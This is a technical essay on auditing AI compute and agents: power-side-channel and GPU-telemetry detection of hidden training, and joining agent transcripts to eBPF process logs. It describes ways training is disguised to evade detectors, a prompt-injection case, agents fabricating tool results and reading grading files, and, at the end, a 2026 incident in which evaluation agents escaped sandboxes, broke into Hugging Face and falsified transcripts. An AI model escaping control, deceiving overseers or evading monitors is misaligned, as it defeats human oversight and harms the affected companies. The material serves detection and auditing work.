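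For `chat-7b`, the auditor would start from a higher probability than 1 in 100, because the shell session, the jump in traffic between the servers and the repeated 98 GB writes would, if the records contained them, already make training quite likely. If the auditor put the chance of training at one half, a reliable alarm would raise it to about 97%. That figure assumes that the alarm adds independent evidence, which is doubtful if one innocent cause, such as an unusual way of serving the model, could explain both the alarm and the other signs.

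The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret because its weight depends on whether the party disguised its workload. If it did not, a clean result would lower the chance of training from 50% to about 1%. If it used a disguise that the classifier detects 43% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 37%, so a clean result from this classifier is weak evidence that a capable adversary did no training.

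### When the readings themselves are in doubt

All these rates rest on the assumption that the readings are genuine. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, nobody altered the NVML values or replaced them with values from a different job. The assumption often fails on the machines an auditor will encounter today. Monfared and colleagues point out that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that someone with enough control over the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters.

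A cloud provider can usually rely on a GPU's readings if it runs the driver itself. When a tenant gets a whole GPU inside a virtual machine, however, the driver normally runs in the tenant's operating system, and the provider gets NVML readings only through software that the tenant could tamper with. For audits of a data centre's operator, who controls all the software, Rahman and Tajdari propose new hardware protection for the readings, together with signed telemetry, so that an outside body can check where the values came from.

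Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted readings by setting the GPU a task and timing its answer. In their memory test, the verifier first fills a large part of the GPU's memory with incompressible random data. At an unpredictable moment in the next two minutes, the verifier sends a fresh random number, and the GPU has to compute a hash that depends on both the number and data scattered through its memory. If another job has pushed the random data out into the server's main memory, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection and the answer arrives late.

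In a test on an H100 holding 60 GB of random data, late answers to challenges took over 350 milliseconds longer than prompt ones, and the two groups did not overlap. Running a 72-billion-parameter model on the chip at the same time took up so much memory that some of the random data spilled out, causing a clear delay. The test used almost no extra power and barely slowed the other work. Its main drawback is that the random data has to stay in memory between challenges.

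The three other tests keep the GPU busy with puzzles made of hashing, long chains of arithmetic or matrix multiplications. If another job competes for the same parts of the chip, the answers take longer to arrive. These tests used noticeably more power, and the hashing and arithmetic puzzles also reduced the number of tokens a language model could generate.

The tests show that a GPU is busy or that its memory is in use, but not whether the GPU is being used for training. Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure error rates, so nobody can yet repeat the base-rate calculation for their method.

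On one of the H200s running `chat-7b`, 60 GB of random data would leave 81 GB free. That is ample for serving the model but too little for training with a complete copy on each GPU, which takes 112 GB. But developers routinely split that 112 GB among the GPUs of a server, which comes to 14 GB on each of eight, plus working space. The memory test therefore couldn't rule out training here. It would work better on a GPU that its owner has declared idle, because the verifier could then fill nearly all the memory and leave no room for a hidden job.

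The verifier still needs the operator's help to load the data and send the challenges, but a sensor outside the machine can work without that help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used such a sensor to measure the current that a GPU draws.

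## Power measurements taken outside the machine

An outside body can't rely on GPU readings that pass through the operator's software, because that software could, for example, replay old readings from a permitted job while a different job runs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a better classifier wouldn't help, because it would never receive the real readings.

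A sensor on the power cable avoids the problem. The auditor can own it and seal it against tampering, so the operator can't alter its readings, though they can still change what the GPU does. However, the auditor needs physical access to the hardware and, in Gargiulo and Kulp's view, probably a continuous presence on site. If the sensor wasn't already installed, an auditor who becomes suspicious of `chat-7b` on the fourth day can't get a power trace of the third evening.

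### The Rogowski coil

Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson all used a Rogowski coil, a thin coil of wire bent into a loop. The loop opens at one end, so a technician can wrap it around a cable without cutting the cable. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too, which produces a voltage in the coil proportional to how fast the current is changing. A circuit adds up this voltage over time to recover the current's waveform.

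A steady current produces no voltage in the coil, so a GPU drawing a constant 10 amps would look the same as one drawing a constant 40. The probes in these experiments respond only to variations of about 34 cycles a second or faster, so they can't measure total energy. They can reveal slower patterns indirectly, because the strength of the fast variations changes as the GPU switches between kinds of work.

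Both experiments used an H200 NVL GPU, a plug-in card with its own power cable. Servers with eight GPUs usually power them through a shared board, so the auditor of `chat-7b` might not find a separate cable for each GPU.

### How training and serving draw power

In each training step, power is high during the forward and backward passes and dips briefly during the weight update, which mostly moves numbers to and from memory. In jobs that use many GPUs, power also dips while the GPUs combine their gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model based on published measurements of large training runs. In that model, the cycle repeats about once a second, and power falls by about 30% while the GPUs combine their gradients.

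Serving a model alternates between reading prompts (prefill), which takes short bursts of heavy arithmetic, and generating answers (decode), which draws less power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes GPUs moving rapidly between prefill, decode and idle as requests arrive. If users send requests at random times, these changes occur at irregular intervals.

Serving can also draw power in a regular pattern. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) describes tests in which a group of requests started together and finished at about the same time, so the power pattern repeated with each new group. Saving a checkpoint during fine-tuning produced large periodic drops in power that steady serving lacked. A regular pattern therefore gives an auditor reason to suspect training but doesn't prove it.

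### Recognising training from the current

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current drawn by a single H200 for five seconds at a time, taking ten million readings a second. Of their 930 recordings, 680 came from seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three forms of training. The other 250 came from twenty-five non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle.

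The classifier first decides whether a recording shows AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models withheld from its training, whereas always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Its macro F1 score, the unweighted average of the three classes' F1 scores, was 0.955. It was still right 94.6% of the time when the sampling rate was reduced to about 38,000 readings a second, so a verifier could use cheaper equipment and store far less data.

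The two researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three.

| Disguise withheld from the classifier's training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Three of the four | At least 99% |
| Diluted low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra rule that looks for the dip during the weight update | At least 98% |

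Gargiulo and Kulp added the extra rule specifically to catch the fourth disguise, so 98% is probably too optimistic for a disguise nobody has seen yet. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69% on the models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown.

A real chat service would be harder to classify than the recorded inference workloads, in which the models read prompts but never generated answers. The researchers also chose settings that ensured every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. If `chat-7b` trained with ten-second steps, a five-second recording would miss the update about half the time, so the auditor would need longer recordings.

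### Checking work against its declaration

A classifier that sorts work into known classes can fail on work that differs from the examples it learned from. Kimpson tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from an H200 NVL. The version trained on disguised examples labelled all the declared prefill as training. The version trained without them mislabelled only 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

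Kimpson's own detector is a one-class detector, which needs no examples of model training. The operator declares what the GPU will run, the verifier records the current while the GPU runs it, and the software learns from those recordings alone. It then checks for any departure from the declared work, rather than for resemblance to training as a classifier of known classes would.

The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded data at random points. An ordinary five-second window has many similar neighbours, so it takes many splits to separate, whereas an unusual window is separated after a few. The detector gives higher scores to windows that take fewer splits, and flags any window that scores above a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95% of windows in a separate set of declared recordings fell below it. An alarm starts when the detector flags three out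 of five consecutive windows.

The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings and a small language model with 168 million parameters. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On the test day, it also found all 188 training episodes hidden in declared serving, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds. The median delay was 3.0 seconds for 141 of these episodes. In the other 47, an alarm was already on when the training began.

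An alarm from this detector indicates undeclared work, which includes much more than training. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and the scores for that work overlapped with those for training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which inspectors must investigate but which doesn't establish a violation. If an engineer ran a harmless speed test on `chat-7b` at 22:10, the detector might well respond as it would to fine-tuning.

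The detector also depends heavily on its reference, the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU sat idle, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. Leaving idle time out of only the recordings that the software learned from, while keeping it in those that set the threshold, did more damage. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no false alarms that would have revealed the fault. Training that takes place while the verifier is recording the reference can also stop the monitor from detecting episodes without any sign of a fault.

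Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the reference recordings and spread them over several sessions. In a rough test, a monitor using references from a single day flagged 29% of the decode recorded on other days. Verifiers should also occasionally run known training to check that it triggers the alarm, although a partly blinded monitor might catch an obvious test and still miss better-hidden work. A company serving several models under changing demand would need a far larger reference than Kimpson's, and the experiment doesn't show how the effort of recording it would grow.

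### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs with a probe each would raise over 1,100 false alarms an hour. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, about 190 people would have to be checking them at all times. If undeclared work were rare, nearly all the alarms would be false, as with the classifier of GPU readings.

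One alarm is also far too few to establish a rate. The 8.8 hours were almost all idle time, and Kimpson gives a separate 95% upper bound for each kind of work. The table scales these results up to 10,000 GPUs.

| Declared work | Hours watched | Alarms | Hourly alarms on 10,000 GPUs at the observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 8.35 | 1 | About 1,200 | About 6,000 |
| Decode | 0.475 | 0 | 0 | About 63,000 |

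The second row matters more for a fleet that spends most of its time serving users, and its bounds range from no alarms to 63,000 an hour. The test day included no declared prefill, so the false-alarm rate for declared prefill is unknown. The bounds are also approximate because they assume that alarms occur independently, whereas consecutive windows overlap.

A fairly small amount of further observation would settle the question. To show with 95% confidence that 10,000 serving GPUs would together raise less than one false alarm an hour, a verifier would have to observe about 30,000 GPU-hours of declared serving without an alarm. This would take almost three and a half years with one GPU, but three hours with the whole fleet.

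### How much computation a power trace can rule out

A coil can't measure total energy, but other power meters can, and an auditor might hope to turn that total into a number of operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* works out how much undeclared computation would still be possible after such a measurement. It starts from this account of where the energy goes:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + undeclared operations × energy per undeclared operation + overhead

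The meter measures only the chip's total energy use. The verifier knows the overhead, which is the energy the chip uses apart from its computation, only within a range. The energy per operation also varies. On the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of the number format. Even within one two-byte format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because of the data. The same honestly reported job could therefore use about twice as much energy in one run as in another, and the verifier has to accept any total within that range.

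The paper measures the remaining doubt as a ratio, β:

β = largest number of undeclared operations that the meter can't rule out ÷ number of operations the machine could do in the declared format in the same time

If β were 0, the meter would rule out all undeclared work. For the A100, the paper derives an upper bound of 1.16. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip runs some other formats faster than the declared one. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the least favourable value for every unknown quantity at once. An experiment on an A100 demonstrated a β of at least 0.41, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

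The bound mainly assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran in its declared number format. The verifier has to confirm the second assumption by other means. The bound is lower if the verifier can rely on further assumptions. Each row of the table adds to the assumptions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier can rely on | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
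| A trusted meter, and declared work that ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| A re-run of the declared work on similar hardware, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work limited to two measured kinds of language-model computation | 0.071 |
| A narrower range for overhead, because the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 |

The figure of 0.059 is far from what auditors can achieve today. According to the paper, no method of independently observing the chip's clock speed is ready for use, and without one the re-run leaves β at about 1. If the A100 results applied to the sixteen H200s, a β of 0.41 over seven days would amount to about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, which is roughly the auditor's estimate for the whole `chat-7b` job.

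These limits are consistent with the high detection rates from the coil, because Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used the pattern of the current over time to identify the kind of work, while the limits paper uses only total energy to estimate the amount. An auditor could be confident that a GPU began undeclared work at 22:10 and still have little idea how much it did. The limits paper also took its energy figures from the chip's counter. An outside meter would include energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would loosen the bound.

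### From one GPU to a working data centre

No experiment has yet used an outside probe to detect training on several GPUs that share a supply, but Kimpson and colleagues have simulated it. Their software tracks the regular rise and fall that training causes in a whole site's power draw, even when the cycle speeds up or slows down. In five-minute windows, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of windows, which would mean about three a day for each meter.

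The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because that rate is too slow to capture a beat of about one cycle a second. The software also searches only for steps of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would miss the ten-second steps assumed for `chat-7b` unless the verifier extended the search and used longer recordings.

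The hardest to detect of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of the simulated windows. Over a whole day, the software caught 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a separate small training experiment, that disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. These figures are encouraging, but the researchers wrote their own model of inference and haven't checked it against measurements. Batch inference and a GPU's own power management can both produce a regular power pattern like that of training. Equipment that smooths a site's demand for the electricity grid could flatten the training pattern, so the meter should sit between that equipment and the GPUs.

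*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more pessimistic about measurements from outside the site. It estimates that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, as many other industrial users do, and says that no power signature distinguishes it at that scale. This is convincing if only the size of the load is known, but it seems too strong if a meter reads the load twice a second. Only measurements at a real site could settle the matter.

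Power measurements are also harder to interpret at sites with several tenants. In their main tests, Kimpson and colleagues gave small background training and fine-tuning jobs only a tenth of the power. In a real cloud, some customers may have permission to train while others have declared only inference. A permitted training run would produce its own regular power pattern, and the software can't identify which customer's run it has detected. A probe on each server would help, provided that tenants don't share servers.

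Even a perfect power trace contains no account, job name or container. If a probe had been running on the third evening, it might have shown a pattern repeating every ten seconds on both `chat-7b` servers, starting at 22:10. The auditor would still need the Kubernetes audit log to learn that an engineer's account had opened a shell five minutes earlier, and the probe's clock would have to match the cluster's.

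## Joining infrastructure records to application traces

Suppose the auditor asks about the shell session at 22:05, and the party answers that an AI agent opened it. According to the party, the engineer had asked the agent to find out why `chat-7b` was slow and had let it use the engineer's account. The agent ran in its own pod, `ops-agent`, on a third server, and the party hands over the agent's transcript. To test this explanation, the auditor has to find the system event that each action in the transcript should have caused. The third server has a process log, but the two GPU servers do not.

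### What the trace contains

Many AI applications produce their traces with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for logs, measurements and traces. A trace consists of spans. Each span describes one operation, with its start and end times, its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it, and a trace identifier shared by every span in the same piece of work.

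The project also has conventions for generative AI, which specify what a span should hold when the operation is a call to a model or a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes these fields:

| Field | What it holds | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session | Yes, if available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered | Recommended |
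| `gen_ai.response.id` | The individual answer | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | The tool and the individual call | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the tool received and returned | No |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Prompts and answers | No |

With the default settings, the auditor might learn that a tool named `shell` ran for one second at 22:05:03, but not which command it ran.

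The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for a company that sells software for managing AI traffic, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the old page. Software that already used an older version is supposed to keep using it by default, so two traces from the same month may have different field names for the same thing. The auditor should ask which version the party's software used.

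Wang points out that a span exists only if somebody has set up the software to produce it. Even then, the span may not be kept. In NVIDIA's reference design, a central collector can filter and sample the data before storing it, so if a tool call is missing from a sampled trace, the collector may have discarded its span.

### From the agent run to a file

The auditor first matches the agent run to a container. OpenTelemetry data can include the pod's name and the container's identifier, and NVIDIA's design has a collector on every server that can add such details. The pod's unique identifier is a safer key than its name, because Kubernetes may later give the same name to a different pod. If one pod handles several runs at once, the auditor also needs the session or trace identifier to tell them apart.

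The next step is to link the container to its processes. Linux puts each container's processes in a control group, whose name usually includes the container's identifier, so a process log that records the group shows which container each process belonged to. Process numbers can be ambiguous because a process can have one number inside its container and another on the server, and because Linux reuses numbers after processes end. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe this reuse as a problem for monitors that identify processes by number. An auditor can distinguish processes that had the same number by their start times.

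Within the container, the auditor follows the process lineage, meaning which process started which. If the agent started a shell and the shell started Python, the Python process descends from the agent. The process log has to record each start as it happens, because when a parent exits before its child, Linux assigns the child a new parent. Someone who inspects the server later may then find no connection to the agent.

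Lineage also breaks when the agent asks another service to start a process. The agent ran `kubectl`, Kubernetes' command-line tool, in its own pod to open the shell in `chat-7b`. The container runtime on the GPU server then started the shell, so the shell doesn't descend from the agent. The API server's audit log links the two, because the source address in its record of the request should match the address of `ops-agent`.

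Software can also pass the trace identifier from one process to the next. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, a specification with release-candidate status, describes how to store the identifier in a program's environment variables, which its child processes normally inherit. If the process log records these variables, the auditor can match a span directly to a process. The method works well with cooperative software, but a program can change or remove the variable, so its absence proves little.

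Files are fairly easy to match to processes. When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a short number that the process uses for later reads and writes, so the auditor needs the record of the opening to get the file's name. Connections are harder because the kernel's records, like flow records, hold addresses instead of website names. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's system calls from outside the agent, and uses a network monitor alongside it to translate the addresses into names.

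Finally, the auditor has to convert all the timestamps to one clock. The transcript's times come from the application, the process log's from the third server and the audit log's from the API server. The `kubectl` request appears in all three, so the auditor can use it to estimate how far apart the clocks are. If the audit log puts the request 0.8 seconds later than the process log does, most of that is probably clock difference, since a request inside one cluster normally takes much less time. One shared event isn't enough to tell whether the clocks drifted during the evening, so the auditor should look for another near the end.

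The organiser of an evaluation can avoid much of the work of joining records to traces by joining them while the agent runs, but an auditor who arrives after the run can't. *AgentCanary* (2026) describes a system that tests agents' security and attaches process, file and network observations to each tool call as it happens.

### eBPF

Several recent tools for monitoring AI agents rely on eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel itself. An engineer attaches a program to an event, such as a process starting or a file being opened, and the kernel runs the program each time the event occurs. The program can record details of the event and send them to software outside the kernel for storage.

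A fault inside the kernel can crash the whole server, so a part of the kernel called the verifier checks each eBPF program before it is loaded. According to Cui and colleagues, the verifier rejects a program unless it can establish, among other things, that the program can't loop forever and uses only memory it is allowed to use. The verifier doesn't check whether the program reports events accurately, so someone with enough privileges can load a program that ignores half the events.

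Containers on the same server share its kernel, so one set of eBPF programs can watch all of them. An agent confined to its container shouldn't be able to remove the programs, but the server's administrator can remove or replace them. Cui and colleagues state that their tool relies on an honest kernel and loader. An outsider auditing the company therefore can't rely on these records alone.

### AgentSight

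AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues presented in August 2025, uses eBPF to join an agent's conversation with its model to its actions on the machine. A library such as OpenSSL normally encrypts this conversation for transmission. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the library's read and write functions, so it can copy each prompt before encryption and each answer after decryption without any change to the agent's code.

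Other eBPF programs record when the agent or its descendant processes start a program, open a file or connect to another machine. They discard, in the kernel, events from all other processes, which greatly reduces the volume of data.

AgentSight then uses three clues to link an action to a model's answer:

- The process that acted descends from the agent.
- The action came shortly after the answer, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
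- A file name, web address or command in the answer also appears in the system call.

Timing is the weakest clue for matching records to tool calls. If unrelated programs start at random on a server, one every five seconds on average, a half-second window has about a 10% chance of containing one. Over 100 tool calls, about ten would have an unrelated event within that window. Filtering by lineage removes most of these chance matches, but not those from the agent's own background processes.

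Matching records by their arguments can also fail, because the text the model wrote may differ from the text the program received. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from 261 real sessions. The shell tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, special character sequences or long text. Where the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. If a command in the process log differs slightly from the one in the transcript, an auditor should consider this explanation before suspecting anyone of editing the transcript.

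In the last stage, AgentSight gives the joined record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. Zheng and colleagues tried the whole system on three cases:

- An agent was building a piece of software when hidden instructions on a web page led it to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model judged that the agent's actions didn't fit its task.
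- A research agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. The second model identified the loop and its cause.
- Six coding agents worked on one project, which produced 3,153 events after merging. The record showed that some of them lost time waiting for files that others had locked.

These cases show that the join can work, but the researchers didn't measure how often AgentSight linked an event to the wrong answer, or how often the second model flagged honest work. Bühler and colleagues also warn that models used as judges can give different verdicts on the same material, and that text in a tool's output can mislead them. An auditor could reasonably use the second model to pick out the 37 events worth reading, but should base any finding on the events themselves.

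### AgentLoupe

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, object to AgentSight's approach of collecting events first and linking them afterwards. In their main example, an agent writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later. The server's scheduler starts the script, so the resulting process doesn't descend from the agent, and AgentSight's filter excludes it. The one-hour delay is also far longer than 500 milliseconds. The only link between the agent and the later action is the file the agent wrote.

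AgentLoupe links each event to a prompt as the event happens. When its eBPF programs detect a new prompt on its way to the model, they give it a number that labels everything that follows from it. A process passes the label to any process it starts. If a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. Network connections can carry labels too. AgentLoupe logs each event with its label, so nobody has to guess from the timing which prompt led to it.

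The researchers tried AgentLoupe on two cases. In the scheduled-task case, it made 165 log entries and traced the later network connection back to the prompt that had produced the script. In the second case, an agent session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that later sessions read. A separate session followed the instruction after a user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe made 126 log entries and connected the two sessions through the file.

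Bao and colleagues' criticism of AgentSight is convincing for delayed actions, because it follows directly from AgentSight's design. But they argued from the design instead of running AgentSight on the two cases, and they list such a comparison as future work. They did compare how much the two tools slow down an agent:

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
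|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling software | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times and Bao and colleagues five times, which isn't many for agents that take a different route on each run. With its labelling switched off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compiling 0.1% faster, which must be noise. Still, all the measured slowdowns are below about 8%, and Cui and colleagues measured 0.2–3.5% for their own eBPF tool, so slowdown is rarely a good reason for a company to have no such record.

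False links are a bigger concern. AgentLoupe labels a process as soon as it opens a labelled file, even if the file has no effect on what the process does. If an agent edits a settings file that every program on the server opens, the agent's label could spread to all of them. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt and keeping only a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues say they haven't measured how many links their labels wrongly add or miss.

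Cui and colleagues follow files in a similar way and deliberately accept some false links. When a process ends, their tool links it to its parent even if no data passed between them, so that short-lived processes stay in the record. That is sensible for a tool used to find leads, but in an audit finding, a label should count only as evidence that the agent could have influenced an event. The auditor still has to read the file to see whether it did.

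### Five tool calls and five events

The auditor of `chat-7b` has to join the infrastructure records to the application traces by hand. The invented table below covers eight minutes of the agent's run, after the auditor has corrected for the difference between the clocks.

| Tool call in the transcript | Event in the third server's process log | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 22:02:11, read `settings.yaml` | 22:02:11, a child of the agent opened `settings.yaml` | Match |
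| 22:05:03, open a shell in a `chat-7b` pod | 22:05:03, a child of the agent ran `kubectl` and connected to the API server | Match |
| 22:06:40, run `speed_test.sh` in `ops-agent`, with a normal result | None | Call without an event |
| 22:08:15, search the web for documentation | 22:08:15, a program started by the server's scheduler connected to an outside address | Same time, different cause |
| 22:09:20, write `notes.md` | 22:09:20, a child of the agent wrote `notes.md` | Match |
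| None | 22:09:48, a descendant of the agent opened a file with credentials for the `chat-serving` role | Event without a call |

The three matches are good evidence that those actions took place. The second is especially useful because the API server's audit log also records the request, which came from the engineer's account and the address of `ops-agent`. The auditor can accept that the agent opened the shell, but only the transcript covers the next 40 minutes inside it.

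For the speed test, the transcript includes a result, but the process log has no sign that the script ran. *ExecWeave* (2026), which deals with joining such records, points out that a declared command doesn't prove a process ran. The monitor captured the agent's actions before and after, but it may have lost this event, so the auditor should check its count of lost events. If the count is zero, the auditor may conclude that the script didn't run in `ops-agent` at that time and that the reported result has no support. The agent's software may have blocked the command, or the agent may have made up the result, as agents did in some of the transcripts METR examined.

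The lineage shows that the server's scheduler started the program that made the connection at 22:08:15, perhaps to check for updates. An auditor who matched records by time alone would pair that connection with the agent's web search, and would then accept a search that nobody has verified and overlook a connection that somebody should check. The agent's search tool may run on the model provider's servers, in which case the search would leave no separate connection in this server's records. *ExecWeave* argues that a false attribution can be more damaging than an explicit "unknown", and here the auditor should enter "unknown" for the search.

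From the last row, the auditor can conclude that a process descended from the agent opened the credentials and that the transcript doesn't list a call for it. This isn't yet evidence of theft or concealment, because many programs look for credentials automatically when they start, and a script from an earlier call may still have been running in the background. The process may also have opened the file without using the credentials. The storage log could settle that, because it would show whether anyone used the `chat-serving` role from the address of `ops-agent`. If someone did, and read 14 GB of weights at 22:49, the party would need to explain that access in detail.

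### What each record adds

Only the transcript contains the engineer's request. Without it, an auditor can't tell from the servers' records whether an agent that opens a shell on a production server is doing its job or breaking in. Refusals also appear only in the transcript. If the engineer had asked the agent to start fine-tuning the model and the agent had declined, no process would have started, and the servers' records would be the same as if nobody had asked.

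The transcript may also hold the agent's stated reasons, which help an auditor decide where to look. But these are the model's own description and may not be the real cause of what it did. They can also be unavailable, because some providers return a model's reasoning only in encrypted form, according to Bühler and colleagues.

Infrastructure records show effects that the application didn't report. Bühler and colleagues constructed an example in which an agent runs a helper script that somebody has tampered with. The transcript would contain one successful command, while the system calls would show the script opening the user's private keys and connecting to an outside server. Even when nothing is wrong, one transcript entry can cover a lot of activity. In one of their test runs, an agent wrote a few lines of code to look up seven titles in a publication database, and that single action made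 35 connections.

They also ran agents on 77 tasks, three times each, and inspected the system records of tasks where all three runs had passed their tests. In 18% of these tasks the agent did something unrelated to the task, and in 7% it read the files used for grading. They compared the records with the test results, not the transcripts, so a careful reader of the transcripts might also have found some of this behaviour. Still, an auditor of an evaluation wants to know whether an agent read the grading files, and can find this much faster in a list of opened files than in thousands of pages of text.

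*Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) followed 51 effects of faults in the open-source software that agents use. The model could see 32 of them. Another 15 appeared in the tool's result, but the agent's software removed them before the model received it. The last four never reached the tool's result. A transcript that holds only what the model saw would therefore have missed 19 of the 51 effects. The study deals with security faults, so ordinary tool calls may lose less.

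### Plaintext and privacy

A tool that copies text before encryption gets everything the agent exchanges with its model. This can include customers' personal details, unpublished code and passwords that the agent has read from a file. It can also include the secret key that identifies the company to the model provider, which is usually sent in the same request. The stored copies then become an attractive target for thieves, and a company may have legal reasons not to create them.

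If the second model that reads the joined record runs at another company, each analysis also sends the text to one more party. A company can avoid this by running the model itself or by sending only the events. Without the prompts, though, the model would have little basis for judging whether an action fitted the agent's task.

OpenTelemetry recommends that software not record prompts and answers unless the user chooses to. For production systems with sensitive data, it suggests storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the span. This suits audits well, because the auditor could read the times, tools and identifiers for the whole week, then request the content of only the few calls that don't match. For the table above, that might mean three short passages of text instead of every conversation on the server. The company has to set this up beforehand, because the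 default doesn't record any content.

Even a copy made before encryption can be incomplete. AgentLoupe keeps at most about 128 kilobytes of each captured piece of traffic and marks the pieces it truncates. The probe also captures nothing unless it is attached to the encryption function the agent uses.

### When the model runs elsewhere

Many agents run on one company's machines and use a model on another's. The auditor can capture the prompts and answers on the agent's side, but everything between them happens on the provider's servers. The agent's host has no record of the GPUs that did the work, or of any tools the provider ran for the model. The host also can't establish which model answered, because the model's name comes from the provider's reply. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may also be wrong, since some services accept requests in one provider's format and pass them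 to another provider.

The provider, by contrast, may have logs of the prompts and the requested tool calls but no record of what the customer's machine did with them. The identifier of each answer, `gen_ai.response.id`, can link the two companies' records if both kept it. In the running example, the auditor could give the provider the identifier of the answer that preceded the missing speed test and ask whether the stored text matches the transcript. The provider may have deleted the text by then or may refuse to disclose it without its customer's consent.

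## What the records showed in the agent intrusions of 2026

In July and August 2026, investigators had to match the actions of about 1,200 AI agents to records at several companies, and some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Such matching is slow but manageable for five tool calls and one process log.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in isolated environments, called sandboxes, without direct internet access. They could install software from an internal package repository, which Willison (2026) identifies as JFrog's Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used previously unknown flaws in the repository to reach the internet, and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

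METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Three alerts and a match

OpenAI's staff received three relevant alerts before anyone connected the agents with Hugging Face.

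| Date | Record | What responders found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines or ports to see which ones answer | Agents were using the repository to exchange messages and reach other machines | Let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | Alert after the repository stopped working | An unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in | Replaced the repository, blocked the flaw and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
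| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related API calls | A link to ExploitGym | Began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored outside the company | A probable link to the break-in at Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

On the evening before the port-sweep alert, agents had obtained administrator access to the repository and created two administrator accounts. If responders had compared the repository's accounts with a list of approved ones on 27 June, they would probably have found both. They discovered an unauthorised account only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had put the repository out of service. Any busy service can fail in that way, so responders found the break-in only because they investigated beyond the outage itself.

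None of the three alerts was about the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own cloud systems, which the company says played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Agents had first extracted data from a Hugging Face server more than eight days earlier, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. If they had left OpenAI's cloud systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

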